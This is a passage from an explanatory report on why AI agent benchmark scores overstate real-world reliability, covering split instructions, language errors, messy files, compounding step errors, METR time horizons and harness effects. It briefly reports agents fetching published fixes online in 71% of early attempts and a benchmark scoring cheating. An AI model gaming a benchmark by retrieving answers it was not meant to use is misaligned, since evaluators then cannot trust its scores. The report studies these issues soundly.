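Laban and Hayashi then asked whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They defined a model's "aptitude" on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its "unreliability" as the difference between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so they attribute most of the loss to inconsistency. Models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then build on their own wrong answers.

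These measures are crude for pass-or-fail tasks, which make up four of the six types. A model that succeeds in eight runs out of ten and one that succeeds in only two both get an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. The result does show that models could often still solve the split tasks in their better runs, but a large fall in the success rate can appear entirely as "unreliability".

Users can recover some of the lost performance. On four of the task types, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when given the full instruction at once and 59.1 when it was split across messages. Restating everything in a final message raised the score to 76.6, while putting all the pieces into a single message in a new conversation raised it to 90.9. A user who has had to add several corrections may therefore get better results by starting a new conversation with one complete request. Splitting the instruction did not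 clearly lower scores on a translation task, where the model could handle each new pair of sentences separately.

Laban and Hayashi expect larger losses in real conversations, because people change their minds and may never supply everything the model needs. But their simulated user was set up only to reveal the next piece of information, while a person can also notice a wrong guess and correct it. The experiment therefore can't settle whether real losses are larger or smaller.

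Newer models lose less accuracy when requests are split. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an update by Laban's team in which the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the experiment on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Results from 2025 imply a loss of about 28 points for GPT-4o, so the experiment's set-up affected the loss more than the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna did. Neither update covers GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models.

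Li and colleagues also tested whether models' own earlier replies misled them. They replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores for software commands rose by 22.3 points, while scores for code fell by 13.3, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful. On a subset of conversations, neutral replies padded to the original length helped as much as short ones, so a shorter input doesn't explain the benefit.

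Training can also close much of the gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to withhold an answer during the early turns and, on the last turn, to match the answers they had given when they received the full instructions at once. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. Because the model could already produce answers as good as those it was trained on, most of the improvement must have come from using its existing ability at the right moment.

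### Requests in other languages

In robotics, the "sim-to-real gap" is the difference between a robot's performance in a simulator and in the real world. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the term to AI agents and calculate the gap the same way as a shortfall. Their main example comes from an earlier study of agents that receive requests in different languages but use tools that expect English.

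| Model | English errors | Chinese errors | Hindi errors | Igbo errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

The models often understood the request and chose the right tool but filled in its fields in the user's language. For example, an agent might enter a city's name in Chinese characters when the booking system recognises only the English name. This helps explain why every model made more errors in Chinese than in Igbo, a Nigerian language with far less text available for training. Igbo uses the Latin alphabet, so names and codes may need less conversion.

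A firm with Chinese-speaking customers would have badly underestimated Qwen3-Next-80B's error rate if it had tested the model only in English. The model had the second-lowest error rate in English but failed more than eight times as often in Chinese. The firm could probably prevent many of these errors by having its software translate or check the values before running the tool. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their exact error rates are weak evidence about current models.

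### Messy workspaces

Users also leave information where an agent has to look for it. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 437 tasks with unclear requests, untidy files and tools that the agent must find. Some search tasks imitate people who half remember something, such as an anime series, and get details wrong. GPT-5 did best of the models tested, averaging 46.15%.

That score alone doesn't show how much the mess mattered, so the researchers also compared tidy and messy versions of some of the tasks.

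| What the researchers changed | GPT-5, tidy | GPT-5, messy | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tidy | Gemini 2.5 Pro, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put key information in files instead of the request | 61.67% | 49.60% | 33.33% | 18.67% |
| Left the agent to find the right tool | 53.57% | 46.78% | 33.33% | 26.90% |
| Added misremembered details | 48.15% | 40.74% | 27.78% | 25.00% |

Both models did worse with each change, and hiding information in files lowered their performance the most. Each comparison uses a different subset of tasks, so adding up the losses wouldn't predict performance in a workspace with all three problems. Scores were low even in the tidy versions, so messiness explains only some of the failures. Both models date from 2025.

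ShellBench, released on 24 November 2026, covers much newer ones. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports that the benchmark's 100 everyday tasks draw on more than 10 million user requests and place the agent among messy files and conflicting sources of data. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes the source material as patterns in anonymised AI interactions, so the tasks imitate real requests rather than copy them. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that agents receive short requests and must work through emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets and receipts. The OpenClaw Foundation, which released the benchmark with several partners, has an interest in the results because OpenClaw is one of the five harnesses tested.

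In *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026), the best of 12 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of attempts. Of the failures, 51% came from leaving part of the job undone. In a task about planning a dinner party, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but met every requirement in only 152. Most often, they left out the files that supported the budget and timing. Some users would be satisfied with the restaurant alone, so the strict pass mark may understate how useful the agents were. However, a tenth of the runs that met every correctness requirement still failed a safety check, a failure that a user who looked only at the answer could miss.

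GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in three tries on 75.1% of tasks and in all three on 48.8%. If each try had an independent 62.5% chance of success, those figures would be about 95% and 24%. The failures therefore cluster on particular tasks, so a firm would learn more from trying its own common requests several times than from the overall score.

The published ShellBench results don't include the same tasks with tidy files, so they can't show how many of GPT-6 Astra's failures came from the messy files. Faisal also notes that the researchers didn't test the models inside the companies' own consumer apps, where the software around the model may handle a short request differently.

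## Why small error rates matter on long tasks

An agent usually has to get many things right before anyone scores its work. To fix a bug, it may have to find the right file, understand the code, edit it and run the tests, and each of these can take several steps. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing a task of *n* steps is then:

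$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete about 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and almost no thousand-step tasks. In practice, the agent's accuracy per step may also fall during a task, because longer inputs make models less accurate.

A score from short tasks can therefore mislead a buyer even if the benchmark is sound. If the firm that expected to resolve 60% of its issues has issues that need three times as many steps as the benchmark's, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.6³, or about 22%. The longer tasks alone would account for the drop of 38 percentage points.

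By the same formula, the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s* is ln *s* / ln *p* steps.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can handle. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from this effect. Progress can seem to level off on short tests while the tasks a model can finish are still getting much longer.

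### Repair, repeated mistakes and uneven difficulty

Agents notice some of their mistakes, for example when a test fails or a tool returns an error message. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, its chance of getting through a step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With 99% accuracy per step and 90% of errors repaired, that chance is 99.9%, and the agent completes 90% of hundred-step tasks instead of 37%. A test made up of single steps would not show this difference.

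Models vary a lot in how well they recover from errors. Guo and colleagues used simulated banking requests to study benchmark scores and agent behaviour, and scored whether each agent corrected its errors and kept to the correction. Recovery scores ranged from 36.4 out of 100 for MiniMax M3 to 69.4 for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came within 3.5 points of each other on all seven measures drawn from ordinary benchmarks, but scored 37.9 and 60.5 on recovery. GPT-5.5 was better at planning and choosing actions, so their overall scores as agents were similar, at 66.5 and 65.1.

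Among the other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score was 13.7 points below the level its benchmark results predicted, and Claude Fable 5's was 8.0 points above. The recovery scores are less certain than the overall ones, because each model could be scored only on the mistakes it made, and the results varied more between sets of tasks.

Guo and colleagues also restarted saved runs after correcting or corrupting a single step. In most groups of cases, the average task score did not change. The test covered only 13 tasks, but it suggests that a single error determines the outcome less often than the simple formula assumes.

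An agent can also make a mistake too late to fix it. In *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), agents had two hours to speed up a server that runs a language model, and they were scored only on the final server. Of 180 runs, 65% passed the checks on accuracy and cheating. Some agents measured a good configuration partway through but ended with a broken server. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with an average speed-up of 8.08 times, while the larger Claude Opus 4.7 came thirteenth of fifteen with 2.25 times. Failed runs counted as no speed-up, so the ranking partly reflects which agents finished with a working server.

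Some errors also make later errors more likely. This doesn't matter if the first mistake ruins the task, but it can undo much of the benefit of repairing errors. Suppose the agent that repairs 90% of its errors starts with a 1% error rate, and its first mistake raises that rate to 5% for the rest of the task. Its success rate over 100 steps falls from 90% to about 80%, so it fails about twice as often.

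Sinha and colleagues tested for this effect with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and at each turn told them which words' numbers to add to a running total. The models needed no outside knowledge and did not have to plan, but their accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. To separate the effect of past mistakes from the effect of a longer context, the researchers varied how many wrong answers appeared in the history. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, but letting models reason before answering largely did. The experiment used models from 2025 and an artificial task, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it is for a current coding agent.

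Steps also differ in difficulty. If 90 steps of a hundred-step task always succeed and the other ten each succeed 90% of the time, the average is still 99% per step, but the agent completes the task 35% of the time, compared with 37% if every step succeeded 99% of the time. Differences between tasks raise the completion rate, and by much more. If the steps never fail in half the tasks and succeed 98% of the time in the other half, the average is again 99%, but the agent completes 57% of hundred-step tasks. Testers therefore can't predict success on long tasks from an average error rate unless they also know how the errors are distributed.

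### The half-life model

Few tasks divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, uses this measure to define a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. To estimate the horizon, METR runs each task six times and fits a curve relating success to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent can work, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

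Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of that curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. If it gets through one minute with probability *q*, it gets through *t* minutes with probability *q* to the power *t*, which is the earlier formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon *h* then acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

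$$P(\text{success at length } t) = 0.5^{t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the 50% horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon is 0.322 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about 8.7 hours. The 99% horizon is about 23 minutes, and the 99.9% horizon is just over two minutes.

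METR has measured enough 80% horizons to check the first of these ratios. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5. The last row uses METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | 80% horizon under the half-life model | Measured 80% horizon |
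|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

The half-life model comes close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but is far too optimistic for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about three times. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the study's range gives an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 gives only about two hours. A buyer who needs an agent to succeed four times in five shouldn't rely on the half-life model's figure of 8.7 hours.

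The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 are especially uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at that point and had often estimated their human times without timing anyone. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. But even a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours, the low end of the interval, would imply an 80% horizon of 1.7 hours under the half-life model, well above the measured value.

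The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs. For an agent with a one-hour half-life, Ord's formula predicts that success falls from 97% at three minutes to 71% at 30, even though tasks barely get harder for AI over that range.

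The human times also contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. In the same analysis, the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10%, so METR's trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

### Falling failure rates or a mixture of tasks

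Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$P(\text{success at length } t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here *s* sets the scale, and *k* determines whether the failure rate is constant (*k* = 1), falls as the task goes on (*k* below 1) or rises (*k* above 1). Estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Every model's value was below 1 by more than chance would explain, and Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

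With *k* at 0.6, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 4.1 hours and a 99% horizon of about 84 seconds, compared with 23 minutes when *k* is 1. The log-logistic curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs that level of reliability. METR doesn't publish them. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

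Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the fitted curves can't support Ord's conclusion about what happens within a task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of 100 hours. Average success falls 13 points between one and two hours, from 75% to 62%, but only three points between ten and 20 hours. Someone who fitted a single curve would conclude that the failure rate declines, although it is constant within every task. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao proves that a failure rate that *rises* within each task can also produce the curves METR observed.

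Running the same task more than once helps tell these explanations apart. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a two-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a four-hour task succeeds. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If both two-hour runs succeed more often than the four-hour run does, the failure rate appears to rise as a task goes on.

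Zhao applied this test to METR's records. In the original dataset, the results were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate for all five leading models. In the newer dataset, Zhao could compare runs from separate batches for five leading models, and found the same evidence for three of them. When Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on, there was no such evidence for any of the ten leading models. The test also can't distinguish errors that build up during a task from longer tasks being harder for AI than their human times suggest. To tell these apart, researchers would need to give agents shorter and longer versions of the same task.

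If an agent fails at long tasks because errors build up within a task, the firm using it can divide the work and check each part before the agent continues. If the agent fails because some tasks are beyond it, the firm would gain more from identifying those tasks and giving them to people.

### Success on every attempt

A firm that gives an agent the same kind of job every day needs it to succeed repeatedly. Evaluators measure this with pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. It is much stricter than pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Pass@k suits cases where someone can check several answers and keep the best.

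Suppose an agent attempts each task eight times, and every attempt has an independent 90% chance of success. It succeeds all eight times on 0.9⁸, or 43%, of tasks. Suppose a second agent always succeeds on half the tasks and has an independent 80% chance per attempt on the other half. Its average success rate is also 90%, but it succeeds all eight times on 58% of tasks. The second agent is also easier to manage, since all its failures come from half the tasks.

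Testers can estimate pass^k without running every task in groups of *k*. If an agent succeeds in five of six runs, both runs succeed in 10 of the 15 possible pairs of runs, which gives a pass² of 67%. Squaring the observed success rate would give 69%, which is slightly too high because some of the five successes may have been luck.

Current agents fall between two extremes, one where they have the same chance of success on every task and one where they solve each task either always or never. On ShellBench, for example, GPT-6 Astra's failures clustered on particular tasks, but it had mixed results on others. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in six out of six runs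 on fewer than 2% of them.

Requiring an agent to succeed repeatedly also shortens its time horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which all four of an agent's runs succeed half the time. Averaged over models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's original data and 2.39 times shorter in the newer data. Under the half-life model, it would be four times shorter if tasks of the same length were equally difficult. If the observed ratio still holds for the newest models, a 27-hour horizon would fall to about 11.5 hours.

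These measures can still overstate how consistent an agent will be in use. Zhao notes that runs launched together may share the same infrastructure or produce nearly identical outputs, so their results are not fully independent. A firm would learn more by spreading its test runs over several days. An agent that fails a task the same way every time is also consistent, so a buyer needs the average success rate as well as pass^k.

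### Longer horizons with continuing failures

According to Kinniment and colleagues, time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was around an hour in March 2025. Under the half-life model, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. A newer agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete 81% but still fail nearly one in five.

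The headline 50% horizon reaches a given task length well before the 99% horizon does. In the half-life model, the gap is about six doublings. Ord put this delay at about four years when horizons were doubling every seven months. At the current pace, it would be about 22 months, or about three years with a Weibull *k* of 0.6. These estimates assume that the ratio between the two horizons stays the same, which the table above gives some reason to doubt.

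Users also tend to assign harder work as models improve. If an agent's horizon doubles and its users give it tasks twice as long, *t*/*h* stays the same, and so does the predicted failure rate. A firm can therefore see no fall in its failure rate even though the agent has become much more capable, and each failure may now waste a day's work instead of half a day's.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, have clear success criteria and don't require dealing with other people, and METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a comparison with research done inside the company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex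 tasks involving code for running models. Success evidently depends heavily on the type of task, as it would if the tasks were a mixture of easy and hard ones.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons based on METR's measure are 33 times longer than those OpenAI found in its own work. However, Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index instead of using measured ones. By the same method, Naam puts the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success, and horizons are shorter at 80%, so the inferred horizon is probably much too long. OpenAI's results still suggest that agents handle shorter tasks in real research than on METR's tests, but the gap is probably well below 33-fold.

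## Experiments that change the harness

An agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, so a firm that expects to resolve 60% of its issues based on that score may get a different result with another harness. To measure this effect, researchers change the harness and keep everything else the same. Some found no detectable change, while others saw a model's score fall by half.

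### What a harness does

A language model only turns text into more text, so the harness does everything else. It assembles the model's input from the task, standing instructions (the system prompt) and descriptions of the tools the model may use. The model then outputs a request, such as opening a file or running the tests. The harness finds the request in the output, carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next step.

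Some harnesses summarise the older parts of a long conversation, while others let it grow until it no longer fits in the context window and the run ends. Most harnesses also limit the number of steps, the time or the length of each reply. At the end, the harness or the testers' software collects the result for scoring. A fault or a tight limit at any of these points can make a run fail even if the model would otherwise have succeeded.

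A harness can also do part of the task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left those jobs to the model and checked the records against the correct ones. Scores then ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 3.3 70B. Both changes were needed to tell the models apart, because the original scoring gave invented records almost full marks.

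### Large differences between harnesses

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests the same models in more than one harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, which is built for editing code, and 34% in HAL's generalist harness. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%. Each model solved 17 fewer tasks in the generalist harness, which is too many to attribute to chance.

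CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. HAL's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* lists scores equivalent to 13 of 45 tasks in the generalist harness and 20 in a specialised one. HAL's *Claude Code* page lists a score equivalent to 28 tasks, although the model's reasoning setting may have been different.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that harnesses can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is. While the researchers were running their tests, OpenAI removed a setting from the interface for two of its models, which broke several harnesses until the researchers repaired them.

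The adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, can cause even larger losses. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the model GLM 5.1 in the OpenClaw harness with two adapters. With a minimal adapter, the model had to write its code change as a patch, a text format in which a wrong line number can make the whole change unusable. It resolved 19.3% of 350 issues. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the testers' software produced the patch. It then resolved 71.2%.

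With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches could not be applied to the code. About 62% of the rest resolved the issue, compared with about 72% for the full adapter. Most of the 52-point difference therefore reflects patch formatting, which matters little to a firm whose coding tool edits files directly.

Zheng and colleagues also compared seven harnesses, all with full adapters, and ran every pairing three times. The table leaves out one harness that they had tuned on the test tasks.

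| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |

The 24-point gap on Qwen 3.6-flash is far larger than the difference you would expect from rerunning the same harness. Part of the gap may be due to how much computation each harness used. GenericAgent, which is designed to save tokens, cost $39 to run on that model, compared with $104 for Hermes Agent.

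### Small differences and the need for reruns

Many harness comparisons run each pairing of model and harness only once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points with nothing changed. An apparent three-point gain from a new harness may therefore be due to chance.

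Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared swapping the harness with rerunning the same one. They tested seven models in three harnesses that developers already use, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which differ a lot in design. Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens at every step, while mini-SWE-agent's take up 800, and its only tool is a command line. The agents had no internet access, because in early runs DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

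Four of the models attempted a set of 445 scorable tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the difference in pass rate between each pair of harnesses, in percentage points, with 90% intervals in brackets. A positive number means the first harness did better.

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
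| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

Eight of the twelve intervals lie entirely within 5 points of zero, and the other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, the difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points.

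The DeepSeek results show why reruns matter. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Someone who had done only the second run would have reported a harness effect, but over both runs the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

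Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a harness swap and 26% for a change of model. But this count can miss a modest harness effect. If a swap gains 9% of tasks and loses 4%, 13% of outcomes change, just as in a rerun, but the score rises by 5 points. The table above is better evidence that most of the differences are small.

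The largest loss in the table is probably due to how OpenCode handles replies that exceed the length limit. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote such a reply, Claude Code prompted it to continue but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way and 33 of them failed. Those failures make up 7.4% of the 445 tasks, close to the whole deficit of 8 to 9 points, though some of those attempts would have failed anyway. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but this gain could be due to chance.

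OpenCode did better with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of its two OpenCode runs, but 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. That is an average lead of 14 percentage points. This result is less certain than the Qwen loss because it is the largest of 21 differences on a small set of tasks, so it probably overstates the true effect. On the larger set, DeepSeek's lead with OpenCode was under 2 points.

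### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of harnesses explains part of the disagreement. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash appears in both of the larger experiments. On Liu and Han's set of 445 tasks, its scores differed by at most 1.8 points across the three coding harnesses, compared with 10.2 points across the six general-purpose harnesses above. The 14-point gap on the 45 hardest tasks is an exception, but a set that small gives a less reliable comparison. The two experiments also used different tasks, since most of Zheng and colleagues' issues were in languages other than Python. Still, harnesses refined for coding probably perform more alike than a broader selection.

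The design of a comparison can also make harness effects look large. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models with similar coding scores and built three deliberately different harnesses. The most basic could not retry after a tool failed, while the fullest checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, and changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. The experiment shows that such features can help, but the relative sizes of the harness and model effects would have been different with less similar models.

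When a benchmark is nearly solved, scores can vary less between harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks from a repaired version of the benchmark.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

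Dan and colleagues split the variation in individual pass-or-fail results by source. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. In the same data, average scores still range from 92.2% to 95.2% across harnesses and from 88.5% to 97.1% across models. Single outcomes vary so much that differences of this size in the averages explain little of their variation.

These factors leave most of the remaining 65% of the variation unexplained. Each pairing attempted each task only once, so chance can't be separated from any tendency of a harness to suit particular tasks. Pi and OpenCode also used a different version of the Node software from the scoring system, which caused 13 attempts to crash. Five of Kimi K3's attempts crashed in Pi and two in OpenCode, which could account for up to half a point of the 1.7-point gap between the two harnesses.

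Outside coding, recent models can still respond very differently to the same harness. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 laboratory science tasks, such as cleaning and interpreting experimental data. An AI judge scored the work out of 100 using experts' criteria.

| Model | Score in Codex | Score in Claude Code | Gain or loss from using Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
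| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.6 | 22.1 | −15.5 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.6 | 32.0 | −5.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.8 | 47.4 | 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.9 | 47.0 | 14.1 |

The two harnesses' average scores over the four models differ by only 0.1 points, because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. A buyer can therefore learn little from an average over models about the one it plans to use. The two largest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but the two smaller ones might be.

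### Agreement about which model is best

A buyer who is choosing between models may care less about the exact score than about whether another harness would rank them the same way. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measure this with a quantity they call inter-scaffold reliability:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n + \sigma_{MA}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

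*σ_M*² is the variation from lasting differences between models, *σ_IM*² from models being better at particular tasks, *σ_MA*² from models suiting particular harnesses, and *σ_e*² from everything else. With a large number of tasks *n*, the formula reduces to *σ_M*² / (*σ_M*² + *σ_MA*²). If *σ_M*² and *σ_MA*² are equal, the reliability is 0.5. A reliability of 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on every harness.

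Across HAL's nine benchmarks, the estimates ran from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The Online Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, because most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses. Scores can also differ between harnesses when agreement is high, since a harness that lowered every model's score by the same amount would leave the ranking intact. On CORE-Bench Hard, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's results ranged from 13 to 28 tasks.

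When model rankings differ between harnesses, adding tasks to a benchmark would barely make its ranking more reliable. For Online Mind2Web, even unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of specific model-harness pairings were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99 across the nine benchmarks. A buyer can therefore trust a comparison of the exact pairings it might use more than a general ranking of models.

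### Memory and time limits

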